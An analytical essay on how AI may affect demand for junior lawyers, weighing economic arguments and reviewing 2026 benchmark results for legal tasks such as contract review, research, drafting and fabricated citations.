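This is a good reason to distrust claims that rest only on the speaker's word, such as Forrest's comparison of AI with most junior lawyers. It doesn't refute the argument, because outsiders can check each step without trusting Anthropic. Amodei answered people who accuse him of hype by asking, "Well, what if they're right?" Anthropic also seems to act on its forecast. *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes* (Neely, 2026) reports that juniors' share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, though engineering hires at one AI company are weak evidence about law firms.

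Danny David, the managing partner of Baker Botts, thinks that "a profit model built on associate volume is more exposed" when AI reduces hours, and that some other firms may dismiss associates. He told Bloomberg Law, in remarks quoted in Zaretsky's *This Biglaw Leader Thinks AI May Trigger Layoffs*, that his own firm will not. But law firms have interests too, and a managing partner who wants to recruit good graduates is unlikely to say otherwise about his own firm.

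Judges have less financial interest in promoting AI. In April 2024, Sundaresh Menon, the chief justice of Singapore, expected lawyers to turn to AI instead of juniors for research and drafting, according to The Straits Times' *Train law students on how to use AI in legal practice* (2024). Two years later, he warned in a speech published by the Singapore Judiciary that some junior work may be "reduced, reconfigured, or even displaced altogether".

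David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford says firms are racing to build their lawyers' knowledge into AI tools. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), he says this could mean preparing for "a world in which you need fewer human lawyers", although he also thinks AI may create new business by meeting needs that go unmet today. Nik Guggenberger of the University of Houston adds that if the profession moves towards partners working with AI agents, newcomers will find it very hard to enter.

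Some of the most widely shared claims have much weaker support. *AI and the Future of Junior Lawyers* (Melkonian, 2026) describes a politician's post claiming that an unnamed partner had said AI could write in an hour a motion that might take an associate a week. Melkonian, a practising lawyer, called the post overwrought. But many people who run law firms do expect AI to replace junior lawyers. In *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), a partner disagrees with this prediction but says he heard it at every leadership conference he attended that year.

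## The case that lawyers will stay in demand

Gary Wingens, a partner who chairs the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, predicts in a Bloomberg Government article that AI will create work for law firms. He expects private fund managers to use AI to examine more companies and negotiate more deals each year, technology clients to have more inventions to protect, and AI itself to cause disputes and bankruptcies. He concedes that clients' own lawyers, who can buy the same tools, will take some routine work back.

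People who expect lawyers to stay in demand often treat three separate arguments as one: cheaper legal work will attract new clients, lawyers will move to harder problems, and someone has to be accountable for the result. Each implies a different kind of job, and not all of those jobs would suit new graduates.

### Cheaper work finds new buyers

Many people and companies go without legal help because lawyers cost too much. If AI lowers the price, some of this unmet need could turn into paid work. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) makes this case. The paradox goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased England's coal consumption, because they made coal worth burning in more industries. Chang expects legal work to grow similarly, because new clients will come in, courts and clients will expect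 more thorough work, and someone will have to check what AI produces.

The rebound, in economics, is the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels out. Suppose AI halves the lawyer hours in a typical matter. Without new demand, total hours fall by 50%, and with a rebound of 40% they fall by 30%. Total hours rise only if the rebound exceeds 100%, which here means that the number of matters more than doubles. One review that Chang cites puts typical rebounds in energy use at 20% to 40%, with another 20% to 30% from price effects in oil markets, and a British report found that a rebound above 100% may be rare. Demand for legal work may respond more strongly than demand for energy, but these figures suggest that new demand will only partly offset a loss of hours.

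Chang's main example from the labour market is the bank teller. Cash machines helped cut the number of tellers in a US city branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them in cities, and total teller employment grew. But 43% more branches with 13 tellers each instead of 20 would employ 7% fewer tellers overall, so the growth must have had other sources too.

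The unmet need is large. Low-income Americans get inadequate help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to Chang. But many of them couldn't afford even a much lower fee, so part of that need would become paid work only if public money or charity covered it. The gap is probably smaller in Switzerland and Germany, where many households have insurance that covers legal costs.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applied the Jevons argument to legal services, but Fortune (2026) objected that it works only if a lower price unlocks new demand. The price may not fall much either. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes legal outputs, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as winning a lawsuit. If both sides in a lawsuit get faster tools, both can file more, and each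 may pay as much as before for the same chance of winning. Computers, for example, could have made it cheaper for American litigants to exchange documents, but lawyers used the large volume of digital files to drive up the other side's costs. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties hand over more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

This is bad for clients but good for lawyers' incomes. It used to help new lawyers too, because someone had to read the thousand pages. AI can now do much of that reading, so repeating the same contest could produce more documents and fees without creating more entry-level jobs.

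New clients at the cheap end of the market might not help beginners much either. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the software company Clio, in which lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day. Lawyers in small practices spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administration and collecting payment. If AI took over enough of those chores, a lawyer in such a practice could serve twice as many people before needing to hire anyone.

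### Lawyers move to harder work

Big firms traditionally tell associates to go "up or out", meaning advance towards partnership or leave. In *From up or out to up and out*, an April 2026 essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins change this to "up and out" and ask, "if AI automates the base, where does the top go?" Wilkins directs the centre. Roberts is a visiting professor at Harvard and founded Dragonfly Thinking, which uses AI to help people make complex decisions.

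They borrow a distinction from Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, which has invested in both Harvey and Anthropic. Contract review, due diligence and first-pass research count as "intelligence" work because they follow rules, however complicated. "Judgment" takes experience and taste that lawyers build over years. As AI takes over the rule-based work, the remaining lawyers move up to advice that weighs legal, financial and reputational consequences together, and into neighbouring fields such as tax, strategy, AI regulation and geopolitics.

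Roberts and Wilkins think companies wanted this broader advice before ChatGPT existed. The pandemic, geopolitical conflict, and arguments over sustainability and social justice gave companies problems with legal consequences that no lawyer could solve alone. Law firms found it hard to respond. When Eversheds, a British firm, started a consulting arm, one lawyer asked whether this was "just dumbing down". American professional rules also stop non-lawyers from owning law firms, which keeps outside investors away. AI removes some of these obstacles, since lawyers and other experts can share a digital workspace and leave high-volume work to software.

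But others are already competing for this work. Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The scrambled competitive map*, describe the main rivals:

- The Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) combine legal advice with tax, consulting and technology. KPMG has used an Arizona licensing scheme to become the first of them to practise law in the United States.
- General counsel, who run companies' legal departments, are keeping more work for their own staff. In one survey, 65% of departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the past two years, and the share expecting to spend more on outside firms had dropped from 58% to 37%.
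- AI-native firms build their services around AI from the start. Covenant, which has six lawyers, reviews investment fund agreements for about 90% less than the traditional price.
- Deployment ventures put AI to work inside other companies. AI developers set them up in 2026 with investors and large consultancies, and they have none of a law partnership's overheads.

The Big Four may be the least threatening of these for now. Katharine Freeland reports in the Law Society Gazette that their latest push into high-value legal work has stalled, and names conflicts of interest as one problem. Roberts and Wilkins also acknowledge that the Big Four have made only limited inroads, particularly in the United States.

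Profits per lawyer at the 100 highest-earning American firms have risen nearly 54% since 2019. But demand for those firms' work grew by less than 2% in late 2025, compared with nearly 5% at midsize firms. Roberts and Wilkins explain that the biggest firms are raising prices on work that clients are afraid to take elsewhere. Higher prices for the same amount of work make partners richer but give firms no reason to hire.

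Moving upmarket may also fail as a defence. The business scholar Clayton Christensen described how established companies retreat to their most demanding customers while cheaper rivals improve and follow them. In *AI & the Legal Profession*, the presentation that accompanies their essays, Roberts and Wilkins disagree about whether law is an exception. Wilkins expects regulation, the weight of a well-known firm's formal opinion, and the growing number of matters with a legal side to protect lawyers. Roberts answers that every profession believed it had such defences, and that AI keeps automating tasks people thought only humans could do. Roberts has the stronger argument about the tasks themselves, but Wilkins' defences don't depend on AI being bad at law, so better models alone won't remove them.

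Beginners can expect little from either position. Roberts and Wilkins describe several shapes that could replace today's law firm pyramid, in which many juniors work under a few partners. Firms are aiming for a diamond, widest in the middle, where experienced lawyers direct AI. An obelisk would be a much narrower pyramid, and a T would have a thin layer of people on top of automated work. All three have fewer beginners than the pyramid. In a barbell, which Roberts and Wilkins consider the failed outcome, the generation between juniors and partners is missing.

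Clients could speed up this change by paying separately for what they value. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Enabled Firms’ Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* suggests that companies might accept partner rates above today's top level of $4,000 an hour and still spend less overall, because they would no longer buy "high-margin associate work" as part of the package. Demand for legal judgement would then rise, while demand for first-year associates would fall.

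### Somebody has to answer for the result

A client who acts on bad advice wants to hold someone accountable, and under the rules on licences and liability that person is generally a lawyer. This is a strong reason to expect that lawyers won't disappear, because it applies even if AI makes fewer mistakes than they do. This responsibility also takes up lawyers' time. Curl and colleagues point out that even if AI drafts an entire contract, a human lawyer still has to understand what it means for the client.

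Taking responsibility for work requires far fewer people than doing it, though. Chambers' *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm* describes Three Points, where a small number of senior lawyers, with no beginners, handle everything with heavy use of AI. The firm estimates that AI gets them 65% to 75% of the way and that human experience has to supply the rest, such as an understanding of the client's circumstances and sensitivities. Even so, one of its lawyers can handle matters that would have needed three or four at a big firm.

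In a traditional firm, too, a partner who already takes responsibility for an associate's draft can take responsibility for Claude's. New lawyers could do the first check of AI's output, which would keep some of them employed if they can do it well enough.

Thomson Reuters argues that the model also needs reliable sources and expert oversight. In *Legal AI is splitting in two*, a March commentary for Fortune, Thomson Reuters chief product officer Wong (2026) describes a company lawyer who tested Claude on a contract and found that it had drawn on Wikipedia. Wong blames the system around the model, which gave it no legal database to consult. He accepts that Anthropic's plugin handles work such as comparing contracts with a playbook extremely well. But he says authoritative sources are necessary for researching an unresolved question, checking an agreement against statutes, or writing anything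 a lawyer must cite and defend.

Wong has a commercial interest, because Thomson Reuters sells such sources through Westlaw and CoCounsel, and he was writing a month after its shares crashed. His distinction is still sound, although Anthropic's May research connections have since narrowed the gap he identified. His argument is also better news for Thomson Reuters than for associates, because an AI system with access to Westlaw can take over more of a beginner's research than one without it. Thomson Reuters also warns that AI is "hollowing out the developmental pipeline" that has produced capable lawyers.

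### How fast law firms can change

Even if AI could do most of a junior lawyer's work tomorrow, firms would need time to reorganise around it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones, which would favour lawyers whose work relies on judgement.

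Junior lawyers' accounts support the point about organisations. The British news site Legal Cheek (2025) surveys more than 2,000 trainees and junior lawyers every year, and their comments often described how hard big firms find it to fit expensive AI systems into daily work. But those comments are at least a year old and predate the legal plugin.

Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change, and they don't offer their argument as a defence of lawyers' jobs. They cite bans on legal advice from AI as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. So the delay they describe could shrink if lawmakers took their advice.

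Slow change also protects current associates better than it protects applicants. A firm can cut hiring before it has reorganised anything, based on what it expects AI to do later. But a firm that struggles to use its new tools will still need people to do the work, and may regret having hired too few.

The two forecasts agree that experienced lawyers will remain valuable for some time. They differ on these points:

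| Disputed point | Lawyers stay in demand | Entry-level jobs shrink | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | AI's drafts need so much checking that firms still need juniors | A partner can check AI's draft as quickly as an associate's | Error rates on routine tasks, and total time including review |
| Responsibility | The law requires a lawyer to answer for advice | One senior lawyer can answer for many more matters | Licensing and liability rules, and matters per responsible lawyer |
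| New demand | Lower prices bring in enough new work to fill the saved hours | AI does most of the new work too | Prices, number of matters and lawyer hours where firms use AI heavily |
| Harder work | Law firms win it and need more people for it | Rivals take much of it, and the rest goes to senior lawyers | Companies' spending on law firms, and hiring by level of experience |
| Pace | Firms reorganise slowly, so beginners keep their place for years | Firms cut intakes before they reorganise | Size of graduate intakes and number of training places, year by year |

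## Which routine legal tasks AI does reliably

AI now gets most parts of a routine legal task right, but it usually leaves something out of long ones. In tests published in November 2026, the best model met 96% of the individual requirements for legal tasks, but it met every requirement of a task only 27% of the time. The amount of labour this saves varies widely, because a lawyer can check some results in a minute but has to redo others almost from scratch.

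### Long tasks done by agents

These figures come from the Legal Agent Benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and grading criteria that the legal AI company Harvey released in May 2026. It has more than 1,200 tasks from 24 fields of practice and about 75,000 grading criteria, according to *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026). In one public task, an agent receives the contracts of a company that is up for sale, looks for clauses that depend on who owns the company, and writes a report for the deal team. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) scored the first models by an all-pass rule, under which a model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. In May the leading models passed fewer than 10% of tasks.

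Two testing companies now run current models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), with 27.1% of tasks fully right. Astra for Law 6.2, OpenAI's model for legal work, leads Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* with 20.8%. Artificial Analysis also checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Because of this and other differences in grading, scores on the two lists can't be compared directly.

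| Model | Tasks fully right (Vals AI) | Tasks fully right (Artificial Analysis) | Criteria met (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | not tested | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 5.0% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

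Claude Fable 5.2 does badly on both lists, which should interest users of Anthropic's legal plugin. Muse Wonder Full does much better on Vals AI's list than on Artificial Analysis's, probably because it meets most of the criteria but also makes things up.

Gemini 4 Argon meets 96% of the criteria but meets all of them in only 27% of tasks, mostly because Harvey's tasks have about 60 criteria each on average. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all 60 in only about 10% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon does better than that because its mistakes are concentrated in the harder tasks. It still misses about two criteria out of 60 on average, and nobody knows in advance which ones it will miss.

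Neither list includes a score for lawyers. An associate who wrote the same report in an afternoon might also miss two points out of 60, and a partner would add them. So these results can't settle whether Ethan Forrest of Anthropic was right when he said in January that AI does such work better than most junior lawyers. They do show that someone at the firm needs to read the work before it goes to a client.

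Sellers of legal AI tend to quote scores that include partial credit. When Anthropic released its twelve legal plugins in May, Fortune (2026) reported that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.7, had scored 90.9% on BigLaw Bench, another Harvey benchmark. In the same month, the leading models finished fewer than a tenth of Harvey's long tasks. Both figures can be right, because a model can earn most of the marks on nearly every task but full marks on very few.

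Models have improved since May, but part of the rise in scores may come from repairs to the test. The private tasks included 17 criteria that no answer could have met, which Harvey has since removed. Vals AI also found that the AI models grading the work couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, so they had been judging some contract edits without seeing them.

### Contract review and due diligence

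In NDA triage and contract review, the model receives both the text and the written rules to compare it with. That makes the work easier for AI than legal research, where it first has to find the right texts.

The Australian Financial Review had Anthropic's plugin tested within a week of its release. *Anthropic's New AI Legal Tool is Put to the Test by Lawyers* (Drevikovsky, 2026) describes how Sarah Poole, a former lawyer who founded a technology company, spent a morning testing it. On 6 February the newspaper called the results slick, but reported that many law firms were betting on their own research and development and that sceptics doubted machines would ever understand language the way people do. A morning of tests can show that a tool works, but measuring how often it misses a clause takes hundreds of contracts.

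Vals AI ran the first larger comparison of AI tools with lawyers in February 2025. It tested tools from four vendors on seven tasks: extracting data from documents, answering questions about them, summarising, redlining contracts, analysing transcripts, building chronologies and searching American company filings (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). The tools beat a control group of lawyers on four of the seven, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025). Those tools are now nearly two years old, so the result is a lower limit for what AI can do today.

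Newer benchmarks cover redlining specifically. Harvey reports that its model does substantially better on one of them, Redline Bench, than the model it started from. This comparison between two AI systems doesn't show whether a legal department can trust the edits. A company can check this by having a lawyer reread a few dozen contracts the AI has already reviewed, without seeing the AI's results.

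Harvey's benchmark tests due diligence more directly than any other beginners' task. In takeovers and mergers, Gemini 4 Argon met 97.3% of the criteria, which would leave one or two gaps in a report with 60 requirements. Some gaps matter more to a buyer than others. A report that omits the notice period in an office lease is still useful, but missing a clause that lets the largest customer leave after the sale could cost the buyer more than the entire legal bill. DLA Piper's figure of two hours for some due diligence is plausible for producing the report, but a careful buyer will still want somebody to reread the most important contracts.

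### Document review and summaries

Lawyers were using software for document review long before ChatGPT. American courts have accepted programs that rank documents by relevance since 2012, and the parties usually check the ranking by reading a random sample of the documents the program rejected. Language models can be used in the same procedure, but a lawyer can describe to them in plain words what to look for. Some errors are acceptable because human reviewers who read thousands of emails also miss relevant ones.

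Trials with people suggest that how an AI tool helps them matters as much as which model it uses. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI assistant for reviewing debt collection cases, in which a court can rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded. People who used the assistant reviewed cases faster and more accurately. According to the paper, this may be the first study of a legal task to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy.

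The same paper describes a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting, with AI summaries or without help. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone didn't improve speed or quality, probably because readers have to check a summary against the document before relying on it, while a highlight takes them straight to the relevant passage.

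Summaries are still useful to people who would not otherwise read the document, such as a manager who wants to know what a 40-page supply contract is about. The typical error in a summary is omission, which is hard to notice because a summary that leaves out an exception reads as smoothly as one that includes it.

### Legal research

Research is the most thoroughly tested task. In October 2025, Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). The study used 200 questions on American law and gave half of the marks for accuracy and the rest for such things as whether the answer cited good authority. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), the lawyers came from an American firm, had experience researching for clients and worked without generative AI.

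All four AI products beat the lawyers at legal research and finished within four points of each other, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Alexi, one of the vendors, reports 80% accuracy for its own product and 71% for the lawyers. Mondaq reports that the lawyers took 25 minutes and the AI products less than five. However, the published results don't include the market leaders. At least one large vendor took part and then refused to have its results published, which suggests that it did not do well.

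Experienced lawyers scored 71% for accuracy, so it makes little sense to measure AI against a lawyer who never makes mistakes.

AI does less well on harder questions. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practising American lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 research questions, spending about four hours on each. They invented new facts so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Each model could search the web and a database of court decisions for up to three hours. Its answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion on a list, nine on average, and all its sources checked out.

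The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions completely, although it earned 85% of the available points. Across all models, answers to 29.5% of the questions missed at least one of the most important items, such as the central legal conclusion. Models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, getting 20.4% of these fully right compared with 29.9% of the others. More searches and other tool calls didn't help much. Kimi K2.6 made four times as many as Claude Opus 4.8 and got only 15.5% of the questions right.

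Newer models do better. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and two others with 55.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%. The benchmark had no scores yet for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon does well on both this benchmark and Vals AI's list for long tasks with files. But Claude Opus 5.5 is eighth for research and 29th for the long tasks, so a firm should test an AI product on each kind of work it wants done.

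Results also differ by field. Several models get 80% of the questions on health law fully right, but the best score in family law is 45.5%.

Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers grade a sample of the models' answers, but did not have any lawyers answer the same questions. The graders agreed with each other on only about 83% of the individual items, so lawyers disagree about some of what counts as an error.

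Scores would probably be lower than these for a Swiss or German firm, because nearly all the research tests use American law, which has a free database of court decisions and far more training material for models. A lawyer who tried Anthropic's plugin with the American case-law service Midpage found the results "incredibly useful and accurate", according to LLRX's *Claude Legal Is Here, and It’s Worth a Closer Look* (2026). Without a connection to Swiss commentaries, the plugin would rely largely on what the model learned in training, which is a poor source. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%.

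### First drafts

Evidence on drafting comes mainly from randomised trials in which some law students get AI and graders don't know which ones. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with two tools from 2024, o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers) and Vincent AI (a legal product connected to a database). The 127 participants completed six assignments, as LawNext (2025) reported from an early draft. Both tools improved the quality of the work in four of the six. The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six, with some of the best results in drafting persuasive letters and analysing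 complaints. Two law firms and the students' universities paid for the research, and the makers of both tools provided free access.

The exception in that trial was drafting an NDA, the one assignment that resembles the plugin's daily work. Students who used AI did not produce better NDAs. A standard NDA may leave little room for improvement, since a decent template already gets a student close to the best possible result. Across the trial, the tools did not clearly make the work more accurate. Most of the gains in quality were in clarity, organisation and professional style, which a partner will appreciate but which also make wrong answers more convincing.

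In a newer trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz gave about 100 upper-level law students a set of legal materials and a client's problem. Students who used AI to summarise and combine the materials did 50% to 70% better than those who didn't, and finished sooner. At the end, all the students used AI to revise a memo. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, as would be expected if the AI writes better than the average student but worse than the best. The results suggest that AI is more useful at the start of a draft than at the end.

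These three trials compared students using AI with students working without it. None tested how good the AI's draft is when only a partner reads it, which a firm would need to know if it wanted to do without the student.

### Compliance monitoring

Compliance work consists of two different jobs: noticing when something changes, such as a regulation, a deadline or a supplier's terms, and deciding whether the company now breaks a rule.

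Software is good at the first job, noticing, if it is connected to the right sources. The closest evidence on the second job comes from related tasks. Gemini 4 Argon met 98.4% of the criteria in Harvey's data privacy and cybersecurity tasks. Together, all the models Vals AI tested got 22.5% of these tasks fully right, one of the highest shares of any field. Questions on administrative and regulatory law are also among the easier ones in legal research, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 69.7%.

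Compliance officers most fear an answer based on a rule that no longer applies. Drozdov and colleagues tested models on questions that depend on whether a rule is still valid. The models did about as well on these as on the other questions, but still got most of them at least partly wrong.

There is little evidence comparing AI with people on these tasks. In a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues, which *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* also describes, four software lawyers used a specially trained model to check whether data licences permitted a planned use. They saved a lot of time, but Tan and colleagues did not measure the effect on accuracy, and four lawyers are too few for a firm conclusion.

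### Fabricated citations

The best-known error of legal AI is the fabricated citation, a court decision or quotation that the system invents and presents as real. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. References to American court decisions follow a strict pattern of party names, volume, page and year, so a model can easily produce one that looks right but matches no real decision. Without a search tool, it cannot look up whether the decision exists.

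Linking the model to a legal database reduces the problem. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the database for relevant decisions and adds their text to the model's input. The model then bases its answer on that text and cites it. The names and numbers now come from real documents, which the reader can open. But the search may miss the decisive case, and the model may misdescribe a real one or still fill a gap from memory.

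A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). General-purpose models without a database did much worse. The early draft of the paper on the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues reported 11 hallucinations in students' work with o1-preview and three in their work with Vincent AI.

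The best current models rarely invent content when they work from files. In Artificial Analysis's test, Astra for Law 6.2 produced a material hallucination in about one in 33 tasks. Other models do so much more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the leading models in that test, but it also had the most material hallucinations, averaging 1.68 per task. A buyer therefore can't judge a model's reliability by the share of criteria met alone. In legal research, Drozdov and colleagues found that 4.3% of answers met every requirement on the list and failed only because a source was invalid or didn't lead to the authority claimed. Answers failed much more often because the law was missing or wrong.

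Some AI hallucinations reach court before anyone catches them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied reliance on hallucinated material. It had about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

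The total is still growing, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem overall. Some of the recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions.

Most of the people caught in the United States were representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found 885 such cases, compared with 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers were rising, from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in 2026 by October. Where a decision named the tool, it was most often ChatGPT, but some 30 to 40 entries named a product made for lawyers. In one of these, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. These counts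 don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court submissions lawyers write with AI or how many fabricated citations go unnoticed.

Fabricated citations affect the division of work in a law firm less than their publicity suggests, because checking that a decision exists takes a minute and software can do it. A lawyer still has to read the decision to judge whether it supports the argument.

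### Why a high score may not save labour

Someone has to check AI's output even when it is correct, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that this checking can use up the hours the tool saved.

Suppose a company has 100 supply contracts to review. (All the figures are invented.) A lawyer needs an hour for each and costs $200 an hour. AI reviews all 100 for almost nothing, but misses an important clause in three of them. Checking each AI review takes the lawyer half an hour, because finding a missed clause requires reading the contract. For simplicity, assume the lawyer never makes a mistake.

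| Method | Lawyer's hours | Cost | Faulty reviews that remain, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer reviews all 100 contracts | 100 | $20,000 | 0 |
| AI reviews them, lawyer checks all 100 | 50 | $10,000 | 0 |
| AI reviews them, lawyer checks a random 20 | 10 | $2,000 | 2.4 |
| AI reviews them, nobody checks | 0 | $0 | 3 |

An AI that is right 97% of the time therefore saves half the labour if the lawyer checks everything and nine tenths if the lawyer checks a sample. If a proper check took the full hour, checking everything would save nothing.

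Checking a random sample takes little time and helps the lawyer estimate how often the AI fails, but it catches few of the individual mistakes. There is a 51% chance that none of the three faulty reviews is among the 20 sampled, in which case the lawyer finds nothing wrong and may conclude that the AI is perfect.

Checking all the contracts costs $8,000 more than checking 20 and catches 2.4 more mistakes, or about $3,300 per extra mistake caught. If a missed clause costs the company less than that on average, checking the sample is the better choice. That may well be the case for routine NDAs, but it is very unlikely for the contracts of a company that somebody is about to buy. The company would do better to check the 20 most valuable contracts than a random 20, and add a few random ones to monitor the error rate.

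A lower error rate doesn't save time if a lawyer still checks everything. If the AI missed a clause in one contract out of 100 instead of three, the lawyer would still need 50 hours. The company saves time only when it trusts the system enough to stop checking everything. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that AI doesn't need to reach 99.9% to be useful under an experienced lawyer's supervision, and that the interesting moment comes when the lawyer only gives the result "a quick once-over". In the example, that would save up to 40 of the remaining 50 hours.

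A lawyer who reads 97 correct reviews to find three faulty ones will probably get tired and start to skim, so the full check catches fewer mistakes than the table assumes. The same is true of a partner checking an associate's work, but an associate who was unsure about a clause usually mentions it.

### How much a lawyer still has to do

The table below sorts the tasks by what a prudent firm could do with the best models of late 2026, given how often the models fail, how serious a mistake is and how quickly a lawyer can spot one. Tasks belong in the first group only if a lawyer has approved the rules and the firm measures its own error rate. Swiss and German firms should move research one step towards full review or human work unless their system can search the local sources.

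| Group | Task | Main reason | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated with spot checks | NDA triage with an approved playbook | Short, similar texts; a mistake is usually cheap | An unusual clause that no rule covers |
| Automated with spot checks | First sorting of documents in a lawsuit or investigation | Sampling is already normal practice | Relevant documents that it leaves out |
| Automated with spot checks | Summaries for internal orientation | Nobody relies on them for a decision | A missing exception |
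| Automated with spot checks | Alerts about deadlines and new rules | Easy to compare with the source | A source that nobody connected |
| Drafted by AI and fully reviewed | Contract review and redlines | Most points right, but gaps are hard to see | A missed clause |
| Drafted by AI and fully reviewed | Due diligence reports | About 97% of criteria met, but one gap can be very expensive | One or two omissions per report |
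| Drafted by AI and fully reviewed | Research on a well-defined question | About 56% of hard questions fully right | A missing authority or exception |
| Drafted by AI and fully reviewed | First drafts of memos, letters and court submissions | Large gains in speed; unclear gains in accuracy | A polished text with a wrong point in it |
| Drafted by AI and fully reviewed | Assessing whether a company complies with a rule | Strong on privacy law, but few comparisons with people | A rule that is out of date or incomplete |
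| Still done mainly by people | Research that has to reconcile conflicting authorities | Every model does worse on these questions than on the rest | A confident answer that ignores one side |
| Still done mainly by people | Final revision of a strong draft | AI sometimes makes good work worse | Loss of a careful argument |
| Still done mainly by people | Negotiation and strategy | No single correct answer to test against | Advice that ignores what the client wants |

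## How much legal advice AI can give

In tests of routine legal tasks, a lawyer writes the AI's question and includes the important facts. People who need advice seldom have such a question. They may have a letter from their employer and a feeling that something about it is unfair.

A lawyer or a chatbot can answer them at three levels. An employee in Switzerland who receives notice while off sick might get any of these:

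- Legal information describes the law in general. Swiss employers, for instance, can't validly dismiss a sick employee during a protected period.
- A legal opinion applies the law to facts that somebody has supplied. If the illness began on one date and the letter arrived on another, the notice is void.
- Advice also takes account of what this client wants and can afford to risk. It might be to turn down the agreement her boss has sent and ask for three months' pay.

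A lawyer giving advice draws out the facts, finds and applies the relevant law, weighs the risks against the client's aims, recommends a course of action, and takes responsibility for it. AI does best at the middle steps. It is much weaker at drawing out the facts, and some of the obstacles at the last two steps are legal.

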